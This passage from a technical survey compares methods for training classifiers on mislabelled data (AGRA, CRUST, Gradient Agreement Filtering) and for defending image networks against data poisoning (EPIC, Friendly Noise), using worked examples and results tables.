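For m = 32 and ρ = 0.2, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.0313 + 0.0036 + 0.0003 = 0.0352, so the standard deviation is 0.188. Zero is 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, so AGRA would drop about 0.07% of the correct examples. At ρ = 0.4, the mean falls to 0.2 but the standard deviation is still about 0.179. Zero is then only 1.12 standard deviations below the mean, and AGRA would drop 13% of the correct examples. With 512 comparison examples, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.049, and AGRA would drop a negligible share of them. By symmetry, AGRA would keep wrong examples at the same rates.

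These figures are too optimistic because they assume that exactly a fraction ρ of the labels in the comparison batch are wrong. AGRA draws the batch at random, so the number of wrong labels varies, which adds 4ρ(1 − ρ)/m to the variance. The last column of the table includes this term.

| Comparison examples | Wrong labels | Correct examples dropped, share of wrong labels fixed | Correct examples dropped, batch drawn at random |
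|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 20% | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| 32 | 40% | 13% | 21% |
| 128 | 40% | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| 512 | 40% | 0.002% | 0.1% |

Even in the 21% case, the filter is useful, since about 15% of the examples it keeps have wrong labels, down from 40% before filtering. But its mistakes are concentrated in certain training steps. At 40% noise, about one in eleven comparison batches of 32 examples contains more wrong labels than right ones, and in those steps AGRA tends to keep the wrongly labeled examples and drop the correctly labeled ones.

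On a small dataset, a large comparison batch may include the example under test. For the Yorùbá dataset below, AGRA used 512 comparison examples from a training set of 1,340. If they are drawn uniformly, each example has a 38% chance of being in its own comparison batch. In the toy model, its gradient's product with itself then adds 101/512, or about 0.2, to the dot product. At 40% noise, this raises a wrong example's dot product from −0.2 to about zero, so it has a 50% chance of being kept. Excluding the update batch from the draw would solve this.

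How much the size of the comparison set matters in practice depends on how noisy the gradients are. *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization*, a 2024 paper that compares the gradients of whole batches, points out that the cosine distance between them approaches zero as each batch grows to the size of the training set. Nguyen and colleagues varied their reference set from 10 to 1,000 correct examples per class and found no clear trend in how well they detected wrong labels. They suspect that correct examples of one class have nearly the same gradient direction in a trained network, so a few are enough. Such agreement is a far stronger signal than the toy model assumes, and their reference examples were all correct. Tuning AGRA gave M = 32 for one dataset with 48% wrong labels and M = 512 for another with 20%, but M also sets the size of the update batch, so these values don't isolate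 the effect of comparison size.

### Results on seven datasets

Sedova and colleagues tested AGRA on five text datasets and two image datasets. The text tasks were to classify YouTube comments and SMS messages as spam or not spam, TREC questions by type, and Yorùbá and Hausa texts by topic. The labels for the text datasets came from keyword rules. Zellinger's master's thesis on an earlier version of the method, *Gradient Matching for Learning with Noisy Data* (2022), gives the example of a rule that labels any comment containing "subscribe" as spam. The rules vote on each text, and a text that no rule matches gets a random label. The image datasets were CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels flipped, and CheXpert, a set of about 200,000 chest X-rays that may each show several of 12 conditions.

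The classifier was always logistic regression on fixed features, which were TF-IDF vectors for text and the outputs of fine-tuned networks for images. AGRA was therefore never used here while a network was still learning its features, which is when gradient agreement is least reliable according to the previous section.

The table compares AGRA with two methods that rely on the model's predictions. Cleanlab estimates which labels are wrong using predictions from models that did not train on those labels, and CORES² filters out suspicious examples during training. The last column shows results for training on the correct labels.

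| Dataset | Wrong labels | No filtering | Cleanlab | CORES² | AGRA | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (accuracy) | 18.8% | 87.4 | 91.3 | 88.8 | 93.9 | 94.8 |
| SMS (F1) | 31.9% | 71.7 | 80.6 | 85.8 | 87.7 | 95.4 |
| TREC (accuracy) | 48.2% | 58.7 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 63.6 | 89.5 |
| Yorùbá (F1) | 42.3% | 44.6 | 43.8 | 43.0 | 46.9 | 57.3 |
| Hausa (F1) | 50.6% | 39.7 | 40.3 | 51.2 | 46.2 | 78.5 |
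| Average of the five | | 60.4 | 63.4 | 66.1 | 67.7 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 20% | 82.4 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| CheXpert (AUROC) | unknown | 82.7 | 81.2 | – | 83.9 | – |

(F1 combines precision and recall, and AUROC measures how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones.)

AGRA beat unfiltered training on every dataset but was not always the best method. On Hausa it lost to CORES² by five points. On Yorùbá it lost narrowly to Data Programming, a method that models how the keyword rules agree and conflict, which scored 47.8. On CIFAR-10 it matched training on correct labels, though that scored only 1.2 points higher than training without filtering. On TREC and Hausa, where about half the labels are wrong, AGRA recovered less than half of the performance lost to those errors.

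The largest gain was on SMS, where 59% of the messages matched no rule and received random labels. Half of those labels should be wrong, which accounts for nearly all of the 31.9% noise. In Hausa every text matched a rule, so the errors follow keywords, and the gain was smaller. This fits the assumption that wrong labels must be scattered, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

The headline average also overstates AGRA's performance somewhat, because it uses the highest test score among several settings for each dataset. The settings differ in how AGRA draws the comparison batch (at random, or with rare classes drawn more often) and in the loss used to compute the compared gradients (cross-entropy, or a smooth version of the F1 score). With cross-entropy and random comparison batches throughout, the average over the five text datasets is about 63.6, level with Cleanlab and below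 CORES². On SMS, F1 ranged from 49.1 to 87.7 depending on the settings, and both settings that used the F1 loss did worse than no filtering. Zellinger also found that the results depended strongly on the losses and parameters.

### Wrong labels kept and right labels dropped

The YouTube training comments also have hand-checked labels, so Sedova and colleagues could see how many of AGRA's decisions were right. In many batches, AGRA kept a large share of the wrong labels and dropped a large share of the right ones, and in some cases most of its decisions were mistaken. Since 18.8% of the labels are wrong, a rule that kept every comment would have been right about 81% of the time, so AGRA was at times worse at identifying wrong labels than no filtering at all. Training with AGRA still raised the model's accuracy from 87.4% to 93.9%.

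Their explanation is that a mislabelled example can be useful at some stages of training, as with the sentence about the film. That may be part of the reason, but AGRA can also drop correct examples for more mundane reasons. If the biases are left out, a comment that shares no words with the comparison batch has a cosine of exactly zero, so AGRA drops it even if its label is correct. This could happen often, since the batch has only 32 short comments. Later in training, once the pulls of right and wrong labels balance, the reference gradient carries little information about labels, and the cosine's sign becomes close to random. Neither kind of mistake may reduce accuracy much if the dropped comments resemble others that the model has already learned from.

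Dropping examples may also help no matter which ones are dropped, by making training more varied. Sedova and colleagues don't report a run that drops the same number of examples at random, which would have tested this.

The cosine measures whether a small step on one example would, at the current point in training, lower the loss on a sample of the others, so it is misleading to call it a measure of trustworthiness. A correct label makes the step more likely to lower that loss, but a wrong label can also lower it by reinforcing a common pattern, and a correct label on an unusual input can fail to. The cosine also changes with the comparison batch and the stage of training, even though the correctness of the label stays the same.

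A method can improve a classifier without being good at finding wrong labels, so how to judge it depends on the goal. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), a benchmark of detectors, calls their outputs "trust scores". The benchmark compares models trained after filtering with models trained on everything and with models trained only on the correctly labelled examples. AGRA does well on the first comparison, which is enough if the goal is an accurate classifier. Someone who wants a list of labels to recheck needs the score to pick out wrong labels, and AGRA's score did this poorly on the YouTube dataset.

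### Dropping examples or weighting them

AGRA treats a cosine of 0.01 the same as one of 0.9. An earlier method, by Wei (2020), in *Label Noise Reduction Without Assumptions*, keeps every example but gives it a weight. It compares each gradient with the others in the same batch, and the weight of example i before normalisation is

wᵢ = Σⱼ exp(a · cos(gᵢ, gⱼ)).

Wei found three changes that improved the ranking of examples. He used only last-layer gradients, set a to 4 so that strong agreement counts for much more than weak agreement, and summed over only the four most similar gradients. With the third change, an example needs a few close matches but doesn't have to agree with the whole batch. In a batch of 128 from ten classes with 40% noise, there are about eight correctly labelled examples of each class, so a correct example will usually have four close matches, while a mislabelled one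 should rarely have that many.

Wei trained a small five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, using five random seeds. Accuracy was 55.7% with ordinary training, 57.1% with his weights and 62.3% with an oracle that gave every wrong label a weight of zero, so his weights achieved about a fifth of the possible gain. Random weights gave 55.8%, so varying the weights had almost no effect by itself. This is some evidence against the idea that AGRA helps merely by dropping examples, though the model and data are different. On correctly labelled data, Wei's method changed accuracy by up to a percentage point in either direction.

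Wei also used his ranking to drop examples. Dropping the lowest-ranked 20% of each batch beat ordinary training, but he doesn't claim the same for dropping the lowest 40%. With a perfect ranking, that 40% would have been exactly the mislabeled examples, but it evidently included many correctly labeled ones.

A threshold is better than a weight at extracting a weak signal from the reference gradient, but a weight does less harm when there is no signal. In the toy model with 40% wrong labels and 32 comparison examples, the expected cosine with the reference is about 0.011 for a correct example and −0.011 for a wrong one, because noise makes up most of each vector. Multiplying these cosines by 4 and exponentiating gives weights of 1.05 and 0.96, which lower the effective share of wrong labels only from 40% to 38%. The sign test, as calculated above, lowers it to about 15%. If the reference gradient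 has no signal left, as happens late in training, the sign test drops half the examples at random, while the weights stay close to equal and have almost no effect.

### Compared with loss and feature similarity

Both methods are worth their extra computation only if they do better than simpler scores such as the loss. In the earlier example of four film reviews, the mislabelled C had the highest loss and the correct but unfamiliar D had the next highest. If we take the dot product of each one's gradient with the summed gradient of A, B and a second correct review identical to D, we get −4.34 for C and +1.4 for D. The gradient score separates the mistake from the unfamiliar example, which the loss cannot do, but only because the comparison includes a review like D. If we compare with A and B alone, D scores −0.6 and fails the test too.

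A vote among the most similar feature vectors gives the same result. By angle, C's nearest neighbour is A, which has the opposite label, while D's is its twin, which has the same label. The two methods agree here because feature similarity is one factor in the last-layer formula. The other factor, the agreement of the errors, depends on the state of the model. The gradient score therefore adds the most information beyond the loss when correct examples are hard but resemble other correct examples, and beyond the features when the question is what the model should learn from next.

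The extra factor can make it harder to find wrong labels after training. Nguyen and colleagues tested a reference that, as in AGRA, is itself a random, partly mislabelled sample of the training data. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in three classes, they ranked the examples by their average dot product with the reference. Among the most suspicious 5%, 75% had wrong labels, but among the most suspicious 20%, only 34% did. They then computed the average separately for each class in the reference and used the lowest. This raised the share of wrong labels in the most suspicious 20% to 64% and left the share in the most suspicious 5% about the same. The other classes mainly add noise to the average, and AGRA averages over all classes.

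Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, compared feature, gradient and confidence scores on BERT, a language model they had adapted to classify text. Their own feature score uses final-layer features to find an example's nearest neighbours in an auxiliary labelled set, then counts how many share its label. The simplest confidence score is the probability of the given label, which ranks examples exactly as the loss does. The gradient scores became much less accurate as the number of flagged examples grew. Confidence worked well for random errors and badly for what they call concentrated noise, while the feature score remained effective under every kind of noise they tried. With cosine similarity and ten neighbours, the feature score's detection accuracy at 5% noise was 89% on search-engine snippets in eight classes, but only 60% on the two-class IMDb reviews.

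One likely reason the gradients did poorly is that they nearly vanish once a model has memorised the wrong labels, while the features still show which examples are similar. *Detecting Noisy Labels Using Early Stopped Models* avoids this problem by taking gradients from checkpoints around the point where training would normally stop early.

But better detection did not reliably lead to better models. On the snippets with 10% random noise, Dang and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 85.4% before removing any examples. Removing those flagged by the feature cosine lowered it to 79.7%, while relabelling them raised it to 87.9%. The best result, 90.0%, came from the influence function, a gradient dot product corrected for the curvature of the loss. The plain gradient cosine gave 82.9%. With the same amount of structured noise, removal lowered accuracy whichever score they used, though their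 main experiment showed gains from removing such noise. The YouTube case showed the opposite pattern, with poor detection accompanying a better model. The rankings from the three families also had little correlation with one another, so combining them might give a defender more information. But most examples in any such ranking are correct, and their order hardly matters.

Loss requires the least extra computation of the three, since ordinary training computes it anyway. Feature similarity needs a search for neighbours, but it can use a network that someone else has already trained. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) contrasts this with methods that track training, such as TracIn, which follows an example's gradients through training and needs a complete run for each new task. AGRA adds a second batch at every step and a separate gradient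 for each example. With logistic regression, a run took only one to five minutes on a single GPU, though the search for good settings took between 24 and 96 hours. In a deep network, the separate gradients also require a lot of computation, unless the comparison uses only the last layer. This restriction may not make the ranking worse, because Wei's last-layer gradients ranked the examples better than gradients from the whole network.

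## Keeping central examples and dropping isolated ones

Comparing every example with a single average gradient puts correct examples, such as review D, at a disadvantage if they resemble only a small part of the data. Wei's rule of counting only the closest gradients reduces this problem. A more thorough solution is to sort the examples into local groups with similar gradients and judge each example by its group.

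Two methods, CRUST and EPIC, use the same calculation to group training examples. CRUST, from Mirzasoleiman and colleagues, deals with wrong labels by training on the central example of each group. EPIC, which Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman introduced in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), deals with poisoning by dropping any example that ends up alone in its group and training on the rest.

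### Medoids in gradient space

The medoid of a group is the member with the smallest total distance to the other members. Unlike the group's mean, it is a real example with an input and a label, so a model can train on it. To choose a set S of k medoids, both methods try to minimise

Σᵢ min_{j∈S} dᵢⱼ,

where dᵢⱼ is the Euclidean distance between the gradients of examples i and j. Each example contributes only the distance to its nearest medoid, so different medoids can serve different parts of the data.

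Finding the best set exactly would take far too long on a large dataset, so both methods use a greedy search. It starts with no medoids and repeatedly adds the example that most reduces the total distance. The reduction from adding a given example never increases as the set grows, a property called submodularity. This guarantees that the greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reduction, measured from a fixed starting distance.

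Suppose seven examples have gradients with two components. Five form a cluster, with M = (3, 3) in the centre and the others at (3, 4), (4, 3), (3, 2) and (2, 3). The two outliers are P = (−3, 3) and Q = (3, −4). With M as the only medoid, the total distance is 4 × 1 + 6 + 7 = 17, the lowest possible for a single medoid. The greedy search next adds Q, which lowers the total to 10, and then P, which lowers it to 4. The table shows what each method would train on, but it leaves out a mixing step in CRUST.

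| Medoids | Group sizes | CRUST trains on | EPIC trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 7 | M with weight 7 | all seven |
| M, Q | 6, 1 | M with weight 6, Q with weight 1 | all except Q |
| M, Q, P | 5, 1, 1 | M with weight 5, Q and P with weight 1 | the five in the cluster |
| M, Q, P and one neighbour of M | 4, 1, 1, 1 | M with weight 4, the other three with weight 1 | M and its three other neighbours |

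An outlier adds so much to the total distance that the greedy search soon makes it a medoid. EPIC depends on this, because it can only drop an outlier that has become a medoid. But it is a problem for CRUST, because a coreset that accurately represents the whole dataset also represents its mistakes. With three medoids, the weighted sum of gradients is 5 × (3, 3) + (−3, 3) + (3, −4) = (15, 14), which is exactly the sum of all seven gradients, including the outliers. CRUST can therefore exclude isolated examples only if k is small enough, whereas EPIC needs k to be large enough for them to become medoids, but not so large that ordinary examples also become medoids that represent only themselves.

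### How CRUST selects and trains

CRUST repeats these steps at the start of every epoch:

1. Run the model on all the training examples and group them by the class that it predicts, whatever their labels.
2. Within each group, compute the distances between the last-layer errors p − y.
3. Choose medoids greedily in each group, in proportion to its size. In most of the experiments, the medoids make up half of the dataset.
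4. Assign every example to its nearest medoid, and give each medoid a weight equal to the number of examples in its cluster.
5. Mix each medoid with one random example from its cluster, by taking a weighted average of the two inputs and of the two labels, in random proportions.
6. Train on the mixed examples with these weights.

Grouping by class reduces the number of pairs to compare, from about 1.25 billion to 125 million for 50,000 images in ten equal groups. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues state that CRUST is faster than training on the full dataset.

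Grouping by predicted class also makes the distances depend mainly on the labels. The distance between the errors of examples i and j is the length of (pᵢ − pⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ). If the model gives two images nearly the same probabilities, pᵢ − pⱼ is close to zero, so the distance is about 0 if the labels match and √2 if they differ. With ten classes and 50% symmetric noise, if the model correctly predicts a group of images to be dogs, half of them have the label "dog" and about 5.6% have each of the nine wrong labels. The correctly labelled examples therefore form one large clump and the mislabelled ones form nine small clumps. With 40% pair noise, the mislabelled examples would all be in one clump, two thirds the size of the correctly labelled one.

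Mirzasoleiman and colleagues explain the scatter more generally, using the network's Jacobian, a matrix whose rows contain the derivatives of the network's output on each example with respect to its parameters. In typical networks, this matrix has a few large singular values and many small ones. Much as in Chatterjee's account of shared and unshared directions, a network learns quickly along the directions with large singular values and mostly memorises along the others. Correct labels lie mainly along the few directions with large singular values, so the gradients of correct examples cluster, while wrong labels lie mainly along the many other directions, which gives their gradients room to spread out.

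Mislabelled examples can enter the coreset even if their gradients are scattered. In the example with seven gradients, CRUST's usual coreset of half the data would include at least one of the two outliers. On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, however, Mirzasoleiman and colleagues found that the number of mislabelled medoids fell as training went on. They acknowledge that some mislabelled examples are selected early, when the gradients are more evenly spread, and they added the mixing step partly to reduce their effect.

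### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem for CRUST covers a network with a single output, trained to minimise squared error. Each class is represented by a number between −1 and 1, and any two classes are at least δ apart. If the fraction of wrong labels in the coreset is less than δ/8, the coreset approximates the Jacobian closely, and the Jacobian changes smoothly with the parameters, then after enough small steps of gradient descent the network classifies every selected example correctly. It therefore has not memorised the wrong labels in the coreset.

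This condition is stricter when there are more classes. With two classes placed at −1 and 1, δ = 2 and up to 25% of the coreset's labels may be wrong. Ten evenly spaced classes have gaps of 2/9, so fewer than 2.8% of the labels may be wrong. The theorem also assumes a nearly clean coreset, without proving that the medoid search will find one.

The guarantee also does not extend to new inputs. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues argue that the labels in a cleaner coreset lie more along the strong directions, which should improve accuracy on new inputs, but they leave a formal proof of generalisation to future work, so the evidence for it is experimental.

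### CRUST's results and the size of the coreset

Mirzasoleiman and colleagues trained ResNet-32, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with artificial label noise. They also used mini WebVision, a set of 66,000 web images in 50 classes whose labels contain natural errors. Both rival methods in the table select examples with low loss. Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which picks low-loss examples for the other. INCV first uses cross-validation to estimate the noise and then applies co-teaching.

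| Data | Noise | Co-teaching | INCV | CRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% symmetric | 89.1 | 89.7 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% symmetric | 82.1 | 84.8 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% symmetric | 16.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% asymmetric | 84.6 | 86.0 | 88.8 |
| mini WebVision | natural | 63.58 | 65.24 | 72.40 |

CRUST had the highest accuracy in every row. It was also ahead on CIFAR-100 and when the model trained on WebVision was tested on ImageNet (67.36% against 61.60% for INCV). The result for asymmetric noise is encouraging because errors that favour particular classes should scatter less and so be harder to pick out.

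Selecting medoids accounts for only part of these gains. A simpler version of CRUST, which groups examples by their given labels and skips the mixing, reached 90.21 at 20% noise and 84.92 at 50%. At 50% noise that is only 0.1 points better than INCV, less than the variation between runs. Adding either refinement alone gained 0.3 to 0.7 points, and adding both gained 0.9 points at 20% noise and 1.35 at 50%.

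The result at 80% noise is harder to explain. Only one label in five is correct, so if the coreset contains half of the dataset, at least 60% of its labels must be wrong, which is well outside the theorem's limit. The mixing may help, or the cluster weights may, because the correct label is still the most common one among images of the same class. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately only at 20% and 50% noise.

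They also varied the size of the coreset on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise. The smallest coreset, with 30% of the data, had the largest share of correct labels but gave lower accuracy than the one with 50%, because it was too small to represent the data well. At least 29% of the labels in a coreset with 70% of the data must be wrong, and the network eventually memorised them. The best size they tried was 50%, which matched the share of correct labels in the dataset. Someone using CRUST therefore has to estimate the noise rate or try several sizes, whereas AGRA needs no such estimate.

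### How EPIC finds poisoned examples

EPIC mainly defends against attacks meant to make a model misclassify one particular image, called the target. The attacker alters some of the training images, typically 1% of them (500 of 50,000 on CIFAR-10), but leaves their labels correct. The changes are too small to see.

EPIC first trains the network normally for a number of epochs. Then, every few epochs, it chooses medoids within each class, assigns each image to its nearest medoid, and permanently removes every medoid that has no other image assigned to it. The medoids make up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data, and EPIC needs a longer period of normal training when it uses more of them. CRUST instead chooses a new coreset each epoch, so an example it leaves out can return later.

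EPIC also uses the distance between last-layer errors, but it compares only images of the same class. If yᵢ = yⱼ, the labels cancel and the distance is the length of pᵢ − pⱼ. An isolated image is therefore one whose predicted probabilities are unusual for its class. Suppose the model gives two images labelled "dog" a 0.6 probability of being a dog, and gives the remaining 0.4 to "cat" for the first and to "truck" for the second. Both have a loss of 0.51, but the distance between their errors is 0.57. If the model often gives dog images a substantial probability of "cat" but rarely of "truck", only the second image is isolated. With just two classes, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so EPIC can only look for unusual levels of confidence.

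Yang and colleagues compared EPIC with dropping the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, using several thresholds for each. Both alternatives removed more clean images and failed to eliminate the poisons that made the attack work. Those poisons could be near the boundary between classes or well inside a class, depending on the stage of training.

### Effective and ineffective poisons

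Not every poisoned image contributes to an attack. Yang and colleagues tried different combinations of the 500 poisons to find the smallest set the attack depended on. The attack succeeds with these "effective" poisons alone and fails if the defender removes them. Only about 8% of the poisons, or roughly 40 images, were effective when the network trained from scratch, compared with about 90% in transfer learning.

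The difference comes from how much of the network is trained. An effective poison needs a gradient close to the one the target image would have with the attacker's label. In transfer learning, the defender keeps a pre-trained network's weights fixed and trains only a new last layer, so the gradient has far fewer entries and the attacker knows the features in advance. In training from scratch, the attacker has to match a gradient over all the parameters, and small changes can achieve this for only a few images. The gradients of the other poisoned images move only part of the way toward the target's. They become more similar to one another and stay in larger clusters, so EPIC leaves those images in the training set, where they do little harm.

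Yang and colleagues explain that effective poisons become isolated, even though they all imitate the same target, because each starts from a different image and follows its own path from its original class towards the target's gradient. In their CIFAR-10 measurements, the effective poisons became more similar to the target during training, but after a few epochs their gradients were very different from one another.

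In a space with many dimensions, poisons can be isolated individually and still push the model in the same direction together, just as the gradients of single correct examples barely agree but their averages do. Suppose that each poison's gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's gradient, that all the gradients have the same length, and that the poisons' gradients share no other direction. Two poisons' gradients then have a cosine of 0.3² = 0.09 with each other, but the average of 40 of them has a cosine of about 0.89 with the target's gradient.

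This argument requires many dimensions, but the errors that EPIC compares have only one entry per class, so we need experiments to check whether poisons are isolated there. Yang and colleagues checked two attacks. During training from scratch, most of the effective poisons were alone in their clusters at epoch 10, and most of the rest were by epoch 20. In transfer learning, this isolation occurred within the first two epochs. An attacker could try to make poisons that share a cluster, though Yang and colleagues expect this to be demanding and perhaps to weaken the attack.

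De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, found a similar division in transfer learning. They described each image by the means and variances of its activations in different layers of the network. Poisons that failed to influence the model overlapped with clean images of their own class, while those that worked lay among images of the target's class. This supports the idea that effective poisons lie apart from clean images of their own class. EPIC also relies on effective poisons being far from one another, which this result does not support.

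### Attack success, accuracy and running time

The strongest attack on networks trained from scratch was gradient matching, in which the attacker aligns the poisons' gradients with the target's gradient. Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on 100 datasets poisoned this way, training ResNet-18 for 200 epochs. Attack success is the share of datasets for which the model misclassified the target as the attacker intended. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for anomalies in the network's internal features, and differentially private training limits the length of each gradient and adds noise.

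| Defence | Attack success | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% | 1 h 18 min |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 92.99% | 3 h 22 min |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.88% | 2 h 33 min |
| Differentially private training | 2% | 80.71% | 1 h 23 min |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.3% | 92.50% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, 20% medoids | 1.0% | 89.71% | 1 h 35 min |
| EPIC, 30% medoids | 0.7% | 87.05% | 1 h 28 min |

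As expected from the seven gradients, using more medoids leaves more clean images alone, so going from 10% to 30% lowers accuracy by more than five points while attack success falls by less than two. In Yang and colleagues' table, the 10% version of EPIC took 41% longer than ordinary training, although they describe EPIC as needing almost no extra time because removing images shortens later epochs.

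Adversarial poisoning, a defence that creates poisons during training so that the model learns to resist them, was too slow for the researchers to run for 200 epochs. In a 40-epoch comparison, it lowered attack success to 1% with 90.67% accuracy and took 2 hours 2 minutes. EPIC with 10% medoids lowered attack success to 2.7% with 90.92% accuracy and took 22 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for ordinary training. On 20 datasets where the attacker could change the images twice as much, attack success was 90% without a defence, 10% with EPIC at 10% medoids, and zero with EPIC at 20% medoids.

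EPIC did even better in transfer learning. It lowered attack success from 86% to 1% for Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, and from 40% to 0% for feature collision, which moves poisons towards the target's features. Test accuracy did not fall in either case. EPIC was less effective against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack on networks trained from scratch. Attack success fell from 78.54% to 11.55%, but accuracy also fell from 94.42% to 88.28%.

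Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the training loss. It assumes that the squared length of the gradient is always at least 2μ times the loss, for some constant μ. Let ρ be the largest change in the gradient's length that the removals cause, and let ∇_max be an upper limit on that length. Then after t steps with learning rate η, the loss is at most

(1 − ημ)ᵗ × (initial loss) + ρ(2∇_max − ρ) / (2μ).

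If EPIC removes little of the gradient, the second term is small and the loss falls almost as fast as it would on the full dataset. The bound does not show that EPIC removes the poisons, because the loss also falls when training on the full dataset, where the attack succeeds.

### Friendly Noise and later tests

Later in 2022, the same three researchers proposed a defence that adds noise to every training image instead of trying to identify poisons (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, 2022). The noise has two parts. One is the largest change they can find that leaves the model's prediction for that image nearly the same, and the other is random and varies throughout training. The added noise disrupts the finely tuned change to the image that a poison's effect depends on.

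On 20 datasets with the stronger gradient-matching attack, the noise defence and EPIC with 10% medoids both lowered attack success from 75% to zero. The noise defence had higher test accuracy, 91.52% against 90.04%, and took 37 minutes instead of 48. Against Sleeper Agent, EPIC with 20% medoids had the lowest attack success of all the defences tested, at 9.10%, but its accuracy was 86.21%. The noise defence left attack success at 21.52% with 89.76% accuracy, slightly better on both measures than EPIC with 10% medoids. In transfer learning, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 35% of the time against the noise defence, whose accuracy fell to 79.35%. That attack could change the images more than the one in EPIC's transfer tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are no evidence that noise works better there.

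Recent evidence on CRUST is indirect. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) compares methods that choose a subset of CIFAR-10 when 10% of the labels are wrong. Most of them lost accuracy sharply when they kept between 10% and 50% of the images, and methods that try to reproduce the full gradient were among the worst affected. We would expect this from the seven gradients, because a subset that reproduces the full gradient also reproduces the wrong labels' contribution to it. But these methods choose their subset once, whereas CRUST chooses a new one every epoch using the model's latest predictions, so CRUST may perform differently.

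Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested EPIC more directly by comparing it with their own defence, which uses a few examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. They poisoned 20 datasets for each attack at each strength, and counted how many of the images EPIC removed were poisoned.

| Training and attack | Images removed | Poisons removed | Success without defence | Success with EPIC |
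|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, transfer, feature collision | 18% | 374–454 of 500 | 15–35% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, transfer, Bullseye Polytope | 18–19% | 427–481 of 500 | 95–100% | 0–15% |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch, gradient matching | 39–40% | 57–60 of 500 | 75–100% | 5–10% |
| Tiny ImageNet, from scratch, Bullseye Polytope | 40% | 87 of 250 | 30% | 30% |

The transfer results largely confirm the original ones. EPIC found most of the poisons, and although it removed nearly a fifth of the images, test accuracy stayed at about 94.6%.

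The results for training from scratch are less favourable. Removing 39% of CIFAR-10 at random would have removed about 195 of the 500 poisons, more than three times as many as EPIC did. Attack success still fell to 5–10%. If only about 40 of the 500 poisons were effective, EPIC may have removed mainly those and kept the harmless ones, as Yang and colleagues would predict. But the counts don't separate effective from ineffective poisons, so training on a much smaller dataset may have weakened the attack by itself. Removing the same number of images at random would help to distinguish the two explanations.

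Test accuracy in these runs was about 88%, compared with 95% without a defence. Removing images may explain only part of this loss, because Han and colleagues' own defence removed less than 2% of the images and accuracy was still about 90%.

Han and colleagues' results on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes, contradict those of Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues reported that EPIC lowered the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 40% to zero on ten datasets. In Han and colleagues' test, EPIC left the success rate at 30%, removed slightly fewer poisons than random removal would have, and lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 55.7%.

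The evidence is thin for fine-tuning, where the whole pre-trained network is trained further. Yang and colleagues report that EPIC lowered the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 80% to zero. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) lists a much smaller drop, from 46% to 42%, but its citation for EPIC leads to an unrelated paper about language models, so it is unclear what its figure refers to.

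EPIC also did well in *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025), where training started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet. It could remove nearly all the poisons, though it removed genuine images from the rarest group at a similar rate. Together with Han and colleagues' results, this suggests that EPIC needs good features from the start. A network that starts from random weights has to learn what makes images similar from the poisoned data, and until it does, an image's isolation may reflect the state of the network more than the image itself.

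## Filtering groups of examples and averaging gradients robustly

AGRA, CRUST and EPIC need a separate gradient, or at least a separate error, for every example. Large training runs usually don't compute per-example gradients, because they split each batch across several GPUs and each GPU returns only the average gradient of its share. A defender can still compare these group averages and leave some of them out. She can also keep all the group averages and combine them with a robust average, which a few extreme outliers cannot move far.

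### Gradient Agreement Filtering

Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer take the first approach in *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization*. Each training step of their method, Gradient Agreement Filtering (GAF), goes as follows:

1. Compute the average gradient of each small batch, normally one batch per GPU.
2. Pick one of these batch gradients at random to start a running sum.
3. Go through the others one by one. Add a gradient to the sum if its cosine distance from the sum is at most a threshold τ.
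4. If the sum contains at least two gradients, divide it by their number and update the parameters. Otherwise skip the update.

The best cosine distance thresholds were close to 1. With τ = 0.97, two gradients count as agreeing if their cosine similarity is at least 0.03, so they can be nearly orthogonal. The idea came from a ResNet-18 that Chaubard and colleagues trained on pure noise. It reached 100% training accuracy, but after the first few iterations the cosine distance between its batch gradients never fell below 0.99. A threshold of 0.97 would have blocked almost all of its updates.

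They then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with symmetric label noise, and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100N-Fine, which has labels from crowdworkers. The table shows validation accuracy.

| Data | Wrong labels | Ordinary averaging | GAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 62% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 50% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 38% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 20% | 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 11% | 13% |
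| CIFAR-100N-Fine | 40.2% | 52.1% | 61.4% |

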